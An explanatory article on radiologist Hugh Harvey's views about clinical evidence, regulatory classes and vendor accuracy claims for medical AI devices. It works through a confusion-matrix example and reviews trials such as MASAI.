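# Hugh Harvey on clinical evidence and safety checks for medical AI

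## Who Hugh Harvey is and what a medical AI tool must pass

Hugh Harvey is a British former consultant radiologist who runs Hardian Health, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market. He comments often and bluntly on how companies should test that software. He wants makers of medical AI to follow the same discipline as drug makers, which means stating exactly what a tool is for, backing each claim with evidence that fits it, and monitoring the tool after it goes on sale.

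Harvey described his career in an interview with the podcast Global Perspectives on Digital Health. He studied medicine at Imperial College London, finished his specialist training in radiology in 2014 and spent two years in academic research, partly using machine learning to outline structures on MRI scans. After a year at Babylon Health, a digital health company, he worked for three months as a consultant, the senior grade of British hospital doctor. He then spent two and a half years as clinical director of Kheiron Medical. During that time the company obtained what he calls Europe's first CE mark (the maker's sign that a product meets EU rules) for a deep learning device, a tool that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. He then went on to Hardian. According to HDR UK's short biography *Dr Hugh Harvey*, he has helped to CE mark more than 30 devices and has sat on the boards of several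 startups. He is not H. Benjamin Harvey, an American radiologist who also writes about AI regulation.

Harvey told the podcast that regulation comes down to "a benefit-risk ratio". Doctors accept that a hip replacement can become infected and that an X-ray slightly raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer, because the benefits outweigh those risks. The two main dangers he names for AI software are leaked patient data and wrong outputs that lead to wrong decisions. He complains that companies mostly talk about how fantastic their products are. He argues that they must measure both benefit and risk to show that the benefit is greater, and that the more benefit they claim, the more evidence they must provide.

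The comparison with drugs describes what Harvey would like more than what is legally required. Companies in the UK can sell a good deal of medical software based only on their own assurances, which they can't do with a new medicine.

### How far to trust him

Almost everything Harvey recommends relates to the business of his consultancy, Hardian. The firm sells services in clinical validation, regulatory approval, health-economic evidence and intellectual property, according to the notes for The Healthtech Podcast's *What Does the Future of Medical AI Regulation Look Like?* (2025). Stricter rules can bring it customers. Harvey advises startups to spend 5–10% of their budget on compliance, and says he too often meets founders who raise between one and five million and set aside about £10,000. On a budget of £1 million, he would have them spend £50,000 to £100,000, some of which would go to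 consultancies like his. He may well be right about what approval costs, but he has a financial interest in how much startups spend on it.

But the companies that pay Hardian Health are regulated, and the firm's home page carries testimonials from makers it has helped towards European and US approval. A consultant in that position also has reason to want rules that clients can meet, and little reason to criticise a client's product in public.

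Some of his proposals would probably cost him business, so they deserve a little more credit. He wants regulators to publish anonymised accounts of their discussions with companies. He now hears these discussions on private calls and cannot repeat them. He would also like one study, one risk classification and one certificate to serve many countries, which would leave consultants with less work.

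Views on Hardian Health's website are not necessarily Harvey's. His colleague Kristina Melakh wrote the firm's *The mini-QMS for Class I SaMD and AIaMD*, a guide to the paperwork for low-risk software, and Joe Antoun wrote one of its case studies, about a tool for hospital-acquired infections. Some posts listed in the firm's *Insights* also advertise its services.

Harvey's spoken remarks also need checking. In the podcast he said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exists because of thalidomide, which he described as a drug for high blood pressure. The FDA dates from 1906, and thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. The thalidomide disaster did lead Congress to tighten drug law in 1962, so his broader point that harm tends to come before regulation still holds.

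### When software becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose: diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction or treatment. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 set out this definition. The government's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) explains that the definition applies to AI on the same terms as any other software. Whether software qualifies doesn't depend on how advanced it is, so a symptom checker is more likely to be a medical device than an appointment scheduling system, even if the scheduling system uses more advanced AI.

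Regulators determine a tool's purpose from what its maker writes in the instructions for use, labelling and promotional material, as the law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*. A company therefore has a problem if it writes "not for diagnosis" in the manual but promises earlier diagnosis on its website.

The formal statement of that purpose is the intended use, which British regulators usually call the "intended purpose". It sets out what the device does, who should use it, on which patients and under what conditions. Harvey compares it to the leaflet in a packet of paracetamol, because most people know what the pills are for but can check the detail if they need it. The statement matters more in law than this comparison suggests, because the device's risk class and the evidence it needs both depend on it. The UK regulator, the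 Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warned in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) that a vague statement makes it harder to provide sufficient clinical evidence and to monitor the device after sale. In *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, the NHS tells developers that a statement is probably unsuitable if they cannot generate evidence for its specifics.

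"Helps clinicians read chest X-rays" would be a poor statement of intended use because it doesn't specify which diseases the tool looks for, or whether it works on children or on patients too ill to stand for the image.

Harvey complains that outsiders in the UK cannot look these statements up. There is no public record of them for registered devices, although the MHRA encourages makers to publish their own. The FDA releases a summary of each device it clears, including its intended use and the performance the company reported. Harvey wants British makers to do something similar, probably by law.

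A product can also drift from its stated purpose. The MHRA explored this in its AI Airlock, a programme for working through regulatory problems with real products. One product in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* was TORTUS, an AI "scribe" built on a large language model. Scribes listen to consultations and summarise them. TORTUS's maker had declared it a Class I device, the lowest category. If a scribe began to suggest diagnoses, it would have a different purpose, and perhaps a different class, even if the doctor saw the same screen.

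### Risk classes and routes to market

The UK and the EU sort general medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the class determines how much outside scrutiny a product gets before sale. In the NHS guide for innovators, Class IIa includes software whose output may inform a diagnosis or treatment decision. The software is in Class IIb if that decision could result in serious harm or require surgery, and in Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible decline.

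Those examples follow the EU's wording, but Great Britain classifies software differently and puts most of it in Class I. The MHRA (2026) published draft regulations in May that would bring many other classes into line with Europe, but software would generally stay in Class I, compared with IIa in the EU, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The draft has no counterpart to the EU's specific rule for software, as Casus Consulting's *UK draft regulation* points out, though it does add a legal definition of intended purpose. Critics immediately objected to the gap. Patient Safety Learning (2026), summarising a report in the *Health Service Journal*, gave the example of a chatbot for people with severe mental illness, whose maker could certify its safety in the same category as a walking stick. The European Commission has proposed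 lowering some of its own classes, which may narrow the gap.

The maker of a Class I device in Great Britain self-certifies it, and no outside body reviews the product or the company's quality system. According to Melakh's guide, the company still has to assemble a technical file, with a risk analysis and plans for clinical evaluation and for monitoring after sale, then sign a declaration of conformity and register with the MHRA. Registration puts the device on the regulator's list but does not mean that the regulator has examined the evidence. The NHS notes that devices that are sterile or have a measuring function cannot rely entirely on self-certification.

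The maker of a device above Class I needs an independent reviewer. In Great Britain this is an approved body, an organisation the MHRA designates to examine the clinical evidence, risk management, quality system and instructions. A pass leads to the UKCA mark. The EU equivalent is a notified body, whose approval leads to the CE mark. Harvey says companies can wait up to a year just for an audit, and he blames a shortage of reviewers rather than the rules.

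Few companies seek the UKCA mark. More than 90% of devices registered for use in the UK carry a CE mark, and in October 2026 the government decided to keep accepting it indefinitely, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). Parliament still has to approve the legislation, which the MHRA hopes to have in place before 30 June 2028, and the existing time limits stand until then, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Of 1,056 responses to the consultation, 608 supported recognition for every device in scope and 335 opposed it. Seven of the nine patient groups that replied were opposed, and the government recorded concerns about safety oversight if devices get no further British review.

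That worry looks partly misplaced for AI software. A notified body has already assessed a tool in Class IIa under EU rules. If the same tool falls into Class I under British rules, its maker would certify it without outside review.

The main US route, section 510(k), instead requires a company to show the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The company may have to supply test results, sometimes from patients. But because the comparison is with the older device, a new tool can pass by performing about as well as one that was never shown to improve patients' health.

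Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) describes an amendment to the Health Bill, tabled by the British government in September 2026, that would let the MHRA develop a licensing system. Under that system, devices taking the domestic route could need a licence from the agency itself instead of a third party's assessment. This would bring the regulation of devices closer to that of medicines, the comparison Harvey makes. The same month, the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), whose foreword says that any technology "has to prove its worth". Ministers accepted all 44 recommendations in October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). These are still plans, and a company selling software today works under the 2002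 regulations.

### Four questions about one chest X-ray tool

Sales talk about medical AI tends to mix four questions that different people have to answer: whether the product may be sold, whether it is safe to install in a given hospital, whether it is worth the money, and whether it still works.

Suppose a company builds a tool that picks out chest X-rays with signs of possible lung cancer and moves them to the front of the radiologist's queue. The tool is intended for adults whose GP has sent them for an X-ray, not for children or hospital inpatients, and a radiologist still reads every image. The company wants to sell across Europe, and because a wrongly delayed image could do serious harm, it puts the tool in Class IIb. A notified body reviews the file and issues a certificate. The company then applies the CE mark, registers with the MHRA and may sell the tool in Great Britain. If it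 had aimed only at the British market, it might have tried to argue for Class I, in which case no outsider would have looked at its study before the first sale.

So the tool can be sold, but the hospital that buys it has its own X-ray machines and an image archive that the company has never seen. The archive might drop the tool's warning flag when it passes an image on, or staff might come to assume that an image without a flag is clear and leave it until Monday. A notified body in another country cannot foresee all such hazards, so the maker and the hospital have to work through them together. Two NHS safety standards set out their duties, DCB0129 for the maker and DCB0160 for the hospital.

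Even a safe tool may not be worth buying. If patients at this hospital already wait three weeks for the CT scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, reading the X-ray two days sooner may change very little, while every false alarm adds another person to the CT queue. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on value for money, but the hospital has to judge its own case. A CE mark is not evidence that a tool will save money, even if a salesperson cites it when asked about savings.

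Eighteen months later the hospital replaces two of its X-ray machines and the tool's maker releases an update. The tool may now miss cancers it would have caught when the hospital bought it, and the hospital couldn't tell from the certificate or the business case. The maker has the main legal duty and must monitor the device and report serious incidents to the MHRA under rules that Great Britain tightened in June 2025. But the maker learns of a missed cancer only if someone at the hospital notices it, connects it with the software and reports it.

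## Checking a vendor's performance claim

Vendors of medical AI often sum up their sales claims in one percentage. In *5 simple questions to ask clinical AI vendors before you buy* (Hardian Health, about 2020), Harvey tells hospital buyers to ask about the product's intended use, the evidence for it, the plan for monitoring it after sale, its risk class and its notified body. A buyer can judge a performance figure mainly from the answers on intended use and evidence. The other answers reveal more about the company, and some of the EU law behind them has changed since he wrote.

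### Pinning down the intended use

Harvey invents a company whose FDA-approved system can supposedly "diagnose diabetes with 92% accuracy based on a urine test". He then corrects the claim until it describes something a regulator might have approved.

The system predicts the risk that a patient has type 2 diabetes rather than diagnosing it, and a doctor takes that prediction into account. It is only for patients who have symptoms or are already at high risk. Harvey's final version requires the user to be a trained physician, the patient to be between 21 and 65, and the urine to be a fasting sample that staff collected with one of three named techniques.

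A GP practice that had read only the slogan might offer the test to everyone over 40 at a routine health check. Most of those people would have no symptoms and no particular risk, many would have eaten beforehand, and some would be over 65. For nearly all of them, the practice would be using the device outside its intended use and would have no reason to expect the advertised performance.

A vendor with regulatory approval has already written these limits down in what Harvey calls a Use Specification, which he says buyers are entitled to ask for. It should also list the exclusions and what the company does about foreseeable misuse, such as a doctor trying the tool on a different disease. The FDA distinguishes "intended use", what the device is for, from "indications for use", the exact conditions for using it, while EU regulators accept a single document.

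The evidence then has to cover everything in the statement. If the company tested its system only on samples collected with the first technique, it would have no evidence for the other two, even though its intended use includes them. If it tested only adults between 40 and 60, it would have none for a 30-year-old, who is also included. Harvey says he sees this "all too often", though he names no companies. A buyer can check for it by comparing the hospital's own patients and samples with those in the intended use and those in the study. The 92% is a guess for any hospital patients who fall outside the group studied.

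Companies also cite evidence from other products to support their own. Harvey's colleague Rayan Taher describes this in Hardian Health's *Science Washing in Digital Health*. "Science washing" is Taher's term for using scientific language or selective evidence to suggest more confidence in a product than the data support. If other AI models read X-rays with 90% precision, that doesn't show that a new one will. Taher also objects to companies that call a product "evidence-based" because of one small pilot study that wasn't designed to measure whether the product worked.

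### What "92% accurate" can mean

Harvey tells buyers to walk away from any vendor of a yes-or-no system who can't or won't show them its confusion matrix. This table counts the system's right and wrong "yes" results and its right and wrong "no" results, judged against an accepted reference test. A company that has properly tested such a system must already have these four numbers.

In his example the company has quoted its sensitivity, the share of people with diabetes whom the test flags, and called it accuracy. It has left out the specificity, the share of people without diabetes whom the test clears, which is only 45%. Harvey doesn't say how many of the people tested have diabetes. If 100 out of 1,000 do, the confusion matrix looks like this:

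| | Has diabetes | Does not have diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 92 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
| Test clears the person | 8 false negatives (FN) | 405 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from those four cells. The last column repeats the calculation for a group in which half the people have diabetes, giving 460 true positives, 40 false negatives, 275 false positives and 225 true negatives.

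| Measure | Formula | 10% have diabetes | 50% have diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 92% | 92% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 45% | 45% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone tested | 49.7% | 68.5% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.7% | 62.6% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 98.1% | 84.9% |

So the test the company advertises as 92% accurate is right for about half the people in the first group. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many people do and don't have the disease. This test could reach 92% accuracy only if everyone who took it had diabetes.

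A vendor can use the word "accuracy" correctly and still mislead. In the first group, a test that cleared everyone of diabetes would be 90% accurate but would miss every case.

Doctors and patients mostly want to know the predictive values, meaning how likely a positive or negative result is to be right. In the first group, the test flags 587 people and only 92 of them have diabetes, so a positive result is right about one time in six. In the second group, a positive result from the same test is right more than six times in ten. A company can get a much better positive predictive value by running its study in a specialist clinic, where more of the patients are ill. The buyer needs to compare the share of the study's patients who had the disease with the share at the hospital. This comparison assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they may differ if the clinic's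 patients have more advanced disease that is easier to detect.

When Harvey wrote, device law did not require companies to publish their clinical investigations, so he tells buyers to insist on seeing the results. He also wants to know whether the company tested the system on data from a new location, because performance often drops there.

### Whether the test is worse than a coin flip

Harvey calls the urine test's specificity of 45% "worse than a coin flip" and the test "essentially redundant". That is too harsh, because the test misses 8% of people with diabetes, while a coin flip would miss half. The coin flip would correctly clear 50% of people without diabetes, slightly more than the test's 45%.

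A fairer comparison is with a random method that catches as many cases. To flag 92% of people with diabetes at random, a clinic would have to flag 92% of everyone, which gives a specificity of 8%. Random flagging would clear 72 of the 900 people without diabetes, compared with 405 for the urine test. Sensitivity and specificity always add up to 100% for random flagging, and they add up to 137% for this test.

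The test is therefore somewhat informative, mostly when the result is negative. In the first group, a person has a 10% chance of diabetes before the test. A positive result raises that to only 15.7%, while a negative result lowers it to 1.9%. If a clinic used the test to rule out diabetes, 413 of every 1,000 people could skip a blood test, but eight of those 413 would have diabetes and not know it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon they would be tested again and how much money the clinic saves, which may be little because blood tests for diabetes are cheap.

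But Harvey's corrected intended use restricts the test to people with symptoms or at high risk, who may be more like the second group. In that group, 40 of the 265 people with a negative result, or about 15%, have diabetes. Few doctors would send a patient with symptoms home with that risk. The test works best for ruling out diabetes in low-risk people, whom the intended use excludes. A company that wanted to sell it for that purpose would need a new intended-use statement and new evidence.

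Harvey's complaint about the advertising still holds, because a clinic that buys a "92% accurate" test does not expect it to flag 495 healthy people out of 900.

### Monitoring, risk class and notified body

Before signing, it is useful for a hospital to know how much monitoring work it will have to do. Harvey points out that the company can't check its product's sensitivity and specificity in real use unless the hospital supplies follow-up data on its patients, which cost money to collect.

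He advises being very cautious about Class I products, because no outsider has examined them. When he wrote, the EU's old device directive still let many companies certify their own decision-support software. He expected the new Medical Device Regulation to end this from May 2021, with products already on sale keeping their old status until 2024.

The regulation took effect in May 2021, but the EU later extended the deadline for some older devices. Those that their makers certified themselves, and that now need a notified body, may stay on the market until 31 December 2028, according to In Compliance Magazine. The maker must have signed its declaration of conformity before 26 May 2021, according to the Dutch health inspectorate's *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR*. Vendors can therefore still legally offer EU hospitals a CE-marked AI tool that no outside body has reviewed. Buyers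 should ask which law the CE mark was issued under and, if it is the old one, whether the company has signed a contract with a notified body. Hardian Health's *AI-Triage Devices*, a later guide by Harvey and five colleagues, includes that contract among the conditions of the extension.

The urine test would probably come under a separate EU regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body. That regulation has its own deadlines, and its classes run from A to D, so "Class I" would be wrong for a different reason.

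Harvey's question about the notified body mainly checks whether the company understands regulation. He thinks everyone from the chief executive down should be able to name the company's. He says some of these bodies are more lenient than others but declines to say which, so most hospitals can't act on the warning. There were 12 notified bodies under the new regulation when he wrote, and 51 according to a Commission text the Council of the European Union has since published.

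Both questions may soon help buyers less. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would rewrite the rule for classifying software, which could put significantly more software in Class I, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. In *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026), Al-Faruque reported that a Commission official said the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk and keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes. COCIR, the trade body for medical imaging companies, complains in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms in the draft such as "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation.

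The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament was due to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If it passes, more companies will be able to answer "Class I" and "none" legitimately, as many already can in Great Britain, and buyers will have to rely more on their own reading of the evidence.

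The later guide covers AI triage tools, which assess patients' symptoms and decide how urgently they need care. Hardian produced it with Visiba Group, which itself works in AI healthcare. It includes a question about evidence from "populations similar to yours", which is better than the general question about evidence in Harvey's original list. It also adds data protection and points buyers to the EU and MHRA databases, where they can check whether a device is registered.

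### Who polices the advertising

Harvey thinks buyers have to do this checking because nobody else does. In the 2020 post he says that regulators have too few staff to monitor every vendor's marketing, and that medical software has no equivalent of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's code of practice. He repeated the complaint at the British Institute of Radiology's 2022 congress, saying that companies were "still learning what they can and can't get away with" and that it was still "a bit of a 'Wild West'", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Get AI companies to provide more evidence, Harvey urges* (2022).

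In 2020 Harvey wanted an enforced code, but in 2022 he said that a voluntary one "would be a good start". A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, and the worst offenders have the least reason to sign. It might work better if hospitals refused to buy from companies that hadn't signed.

Harvey writes in Hardian Health's *What you can and can't say about your AI medical device* that he saw several vendors advertising unregulated products at their stands at the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He doesn't name the products or say how many there were, so this is one expert's impression of a trade show.

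There is some independent evidence that marketing often departs from what the FDA cleared. Phoebe Clark of NYU Langone Health and colleagues compared the marketing of software-based devices with the summaries of their FDA clearances. Craven (2023) reports in *Study: Some devices claim AI/ML capabilities* that they judged the marketing "contentious" or "discrepant" in about a fifth of cases. The mismatch was over whether the device used AI at all, so the study doesn't measure how often companies inflate their accuracy.

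After describing the RSNA stands, Harvey says it is "comforting" that the FDA has issued new guidance, and he advises AI companies worldwide to follow it. The guidance, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), covers products that the FDA has authorised for one purpose and that doctors may want to use for another. A company that promotes the second purpose takes a legal risk, because the FDA can treat the promotion as evidence of a new intended use, which would need its own authorisation. But if the company shares sound published research in the recommended way, the FDA does not intend to treat that alone as evidence of a new intended use.

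Suppose the FDA had cleared the urine test for diabetes risk, and a journal then published a study of the same test in kidney disease. The company could give doctors the article with a clear statement that the FDA has not approved the test for kidney disease and that nobody has established its safety or effectiveness for that use. It would also have to disclose the approved use, any authors it had paid, the study's limitations and any sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. If it put the article on its website, it would need to use a separate page with no direct link from the advertising. The FDA "strongly recommends" using a separate part of the stand at a trade show.

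These are sensible rules, but they don't apply to what bothered Harvey at RSNA. The guidance covers only products that may already be legally sold for at least one use. It doesn't cover products that need authorisation but don't have it, which existing US law forbids companies to put on the market. The guidance is also not binding, and FDA marks it "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office rules on the information the guidance asks companies to provide. Harvey mentions in his article that the guidance isn't binding, but not that it is on hold.

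The FDA sometimes acts against products sold without authorisation. According to Hardian Health, in July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of wearable health trackers, stating that measuring blood pressure is a medical device function. In January 2026 it updated its guidance on "general wellness" products, which it does not regulate as medical devices. Under that guidance, as Taher quotes it, a product still does not count as a wellness product if its labelling or advertising refers to specific diseases.

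## Deciding which studies are enough

A vendor can report its sensitivity and specificity honestly but have measured them in a way that makes them a poor guide to how the product will perform in the buyer's hospital. In his Hardian Health guide for buyers, Harvey writes that a retrospective study on the company's own data can be enough for regulators if the company also runs a reader study comparing the software with clinicians or current best practice. He says buyers should also ask for results from new sites and for the company's plan to keep performance steady there.

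Harvey is especially wary of devices approved because they are "equivalent" to an older one, since few of them have had a full clinical investigation. But he doesn't tell buyers to insist on a randomised trial, so his standard for them is only one step stricter than the one he describes for regulators. Whether that is strict enough depends on what the tool is meant to achieve.

### What each design can show

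The cheapest way to test the tool described earlier, which moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, is a retrospective study on the maker's own data. The company trains the software on most of its X-rays and tests it on the rest. A good result shows that the software has learned something, but not necessarily how to recognise disease. The test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, so if one hospital X-rays its sickest patients on a portable machine, the software can learn to recognise the machine instead and still score well. The company can also raise the score by leaving out blurred images or by comparing obvious cancers with perfectly healthy chests. The diagnoses used to mark the software's answers may also be wrong. If a radiologist missed a cancer and the patient never had a CT scan, the X-ray is labelled normal, and software that also misses the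 cancer is marked correct.

Testing on data from other hospitals can reveal whether a model relies on a local feature such as the portable machine. One widely used model for predicting sepsis did substantially worse in an outside evaluation than its developer had reported, and it burdened staff with needless alerts. An outside test is more reassuring when the new hospital differs more from the original ones. Another hospital with the same brand of scanner and similar patients adds little. Testing on outside data also can't show what doctors do with the model's results.

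A reader study includes doctors, but the company chooses which ones. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, covers one comparison on chest X-rays in which AI working alone had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 49.2% for emergency doctors and 83.9% for an expert radiologist. A company with these results could truthfully advertise that its software beat doctors, even though it was less sensitive than the expert radiologist.

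The more useful kind of reader study has the same clinicians read cases with and without the software, but their working conditions still aren't normal. Half the X-rays may show cancer, whereas very few of those from a GP's referrals do, and readers who expect cancer are more likely to report it. No phone calls interrupt them, and no patient will suffer if they are wrong. The study also ends when they give their answer, so it can't show whether any patient was treated sooner.

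A prospective study tests the software on whichever patients arrive. If it runs silently, with its output hidden from staff, the hospital learns how often it fails on badly taken images but not how staff will react to its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study in which the AI's output could affect a patient's care. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and if the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Researchers could then count the cancers that only the AI had flagged. But every woman got the same care, so they couldn't compare later outcomes with those of a group screened without AI.

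Other prospective studies compare patients whose doctors used AI with patients whose doctors did not, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a hospital may have hired two radiologists in the same year it bought the software. Radiologists who decide when to use the software may also use it on easier cases. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, cites non-randomised breast screening studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI. AI may have caused those increases, but studies of this design can't rule out other explanations.

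Random assignment takes care of most of them, which is why a randomised trial is the best evidence that a tool changes what happens to patients. A trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. If it counts only the cancers found, even random alerts would probably raise the AI group's count, because they make doctors look twice, so the trial also has to count false alarms. Many tools that predict well turn out not to help. Marwaha and Kvedar reported in *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* that, in a review of 65 randomised trials of AI prediction tools, nearly 40% showed no clinical benefit over standard care.

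The company sells the chest X-ray tool as a way to speed up diagnosis, so accuracy on outside data is necessary but not enough. A hospital also needs to know whether patients with cancer get their CT scan and diagnosis sooner, which no retrospective study can show.

### What companies have published

In a 2020 *BMJ* review, Myura Nagendran and colleagues, including Harvey, examined studies comparing deep learning with clinicians. Only nine of the 81 non-randomised studies they found were prospective. Most of the systems studied were research systems, and reviewers have since looked at products that hospitals can buy.

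Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. In a follow-up with the same main title, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) searched for papers published up to March 2023 on 173 products and found at least one for 66% of them. Both teams sorted the papers on a scale that runs from whether the software works to whether it is worth the cost to society. One paper can count at several levels.

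| Level | What the paper tests | First review (237 papers) | Papers added by the follow-up (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software is technically or clinically feasible | 22.8% | 30.4% |
| 2 | How accurate it is on its own | 64.6% | 57.2% |
| 3 | Whether it changes the radiologist's diagnosis | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| 4 | Whether it changes treatment or follow-up | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 5 | Whether patients do better | 3.8% | 2.4% |
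| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The share of products with evidence at level 3 or above rose from 18% to 31%. This rise is less impressive than it sounds because a reader study counts as level 3, and 67 of the 99 newer papers at the higher levels included evidence of that kind. Antonissen and colleagues report in their supplement that only ten of the 421 newer papers dealt with patient outcomes. The share of prospective studies fell from 19% to 16%, which could be chance. In both periods, vendors funded or co-authored about half the studies.

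Some of the gap in published evidence exists only because products are new. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%. A company without a paper may also have given a notified body a good study that it never published, but that doesn't help a buyer who can't see it.

The follow-up stopped in early 2023, and the large breast screening trials came later. Other areas have moved more slowly. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports that *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a review of papers up to January 2025, still found little high-level clinical evidence for software that analyses lung nodules.

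A team funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which pays for much of England's health research, came to a similar view. It reviewed 140 studies, published between January 2020 and January 2025, of AI that supports people reading scans. Dodsworth and Lawrence (2025) report in *Curb your enthusiasm* that 19 of the 25 studies that measured detection found an improvement, and 13 of 18 found that reading got faster. But most studies tested the AI in simulated workflows. Some found more false positives, which would send more people for scans and biopsies, and few tracked effects beyond the reading of the scan. None of the studies covered patients' experience of AI-supported care. In 2023, 54% of NHS trusts were already using AI in radiology.

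### What the MASAI trial found

The Swedish MASAI trial is among the best current evidence for medical AI. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice in Sweden, or by radiologists using an AI product called Transpara. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones.

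Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0) and did 44% fewer readings. Showing the difference in detection took a very large number of women. After the first 80,033, the difference still narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet*, concern interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so screening programmes aim to keep their number low. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers had planned to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They estimated a 12% reduction, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The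 trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to women. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so nearly all the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Finding cancers that would never have caused trouble would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The European expert panel thinks most of the benefit is genuine,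 because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but it would take many more years to find out whether fewer women die.

A hospital in England could use much of the evidence from MASAI, but not all of it. England invites women for screening every three years from age 50, while Sweden starts at 40 and screens more often. A longer gap leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls the bar for starting to use the software "rather low", since a clinic mainly has to connect it to its existing IT. But Dodsworth and Lawrence say that fitting AI into the NHS's many different IT systems is "no small task". England is now running its own trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

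The Swedish result also bears on an argument Harvey made two years earlier with two Dutch colleagues. *The emperor has few clothes* (Huisman, van Ginneken and Harvey, 2024), an editorial in *European Radiology*, argued that AI had contributed little to radiology in rich countries. According to a summary by the European Society of Radiology, they wrote that adding a narrow AI tool saves no upfront costs if radiologists still have to read every image in full. They expected real value only once AI could handle simple tasks by itself, and they wanted developers to work on duller jobs such as choosing scan settings and summarising findings. The criticism came partly from inside the industry, as van Ginneken co-founded Thirona, which sells AI for lung scans.

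MASAI supports their reasoning more than their pessimism. The radiologists saved time because the software let most mammograms go to one reader instead of two. Most chest X-rays in Britain already have only one reader, and a tool that reorders the queue leaves that radiologist with the same number of images to read. A hospital hoping to save staff time should ask where the saving would come from.

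### Whether algorithms are like drugs

Harvey made his comparison with medicines in *Algorithms are the New Drugs*, an essay published in Towards Data Science while he was a practising radiologist. Much of it is a business forecast. He expected AI companies to need medical teams to vet their publicity, as drug companies do, and hospitals to hire "algorithmists" to choose and oversee software, much as pharmacists oversee medicines.

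The part about evidence holds up fairly well. Drug companies test a new compound on a few people for safety, then on more, then in a large comparison that is usually randomised, and they keep studying it after launch, in Phase IV. Harvey mentions only Phase IV, but the earlier stages are easy to adapt to AI: a retrospective test, a silent run in a working hospital, then a trial. Each stage gives developers a chance to stop before the next one puts more patients at risk. Harvey also wants harm reported as it is for medicines. If software meant to detect an irregular heartbeat fails to do so and a patient is hurt, both the developer and the safety authority should hear of it.

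Harvey acknowledged that drug companies can behave badly, quoting the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre on their badly designed trials in unrepresentative patients. He also said he had yet to see a deep learning paper report that its algorithm didn't work. Researchers have since adapted medicine's standard checklist for reporting randomised trials to AI. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items, including a clear description of the AI and the skills its users need, according to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. A companion checklist covers trial plans. Harvey and the Australian radiologist L. Oakden-Rayner discussed both checklists in a commentary that year.

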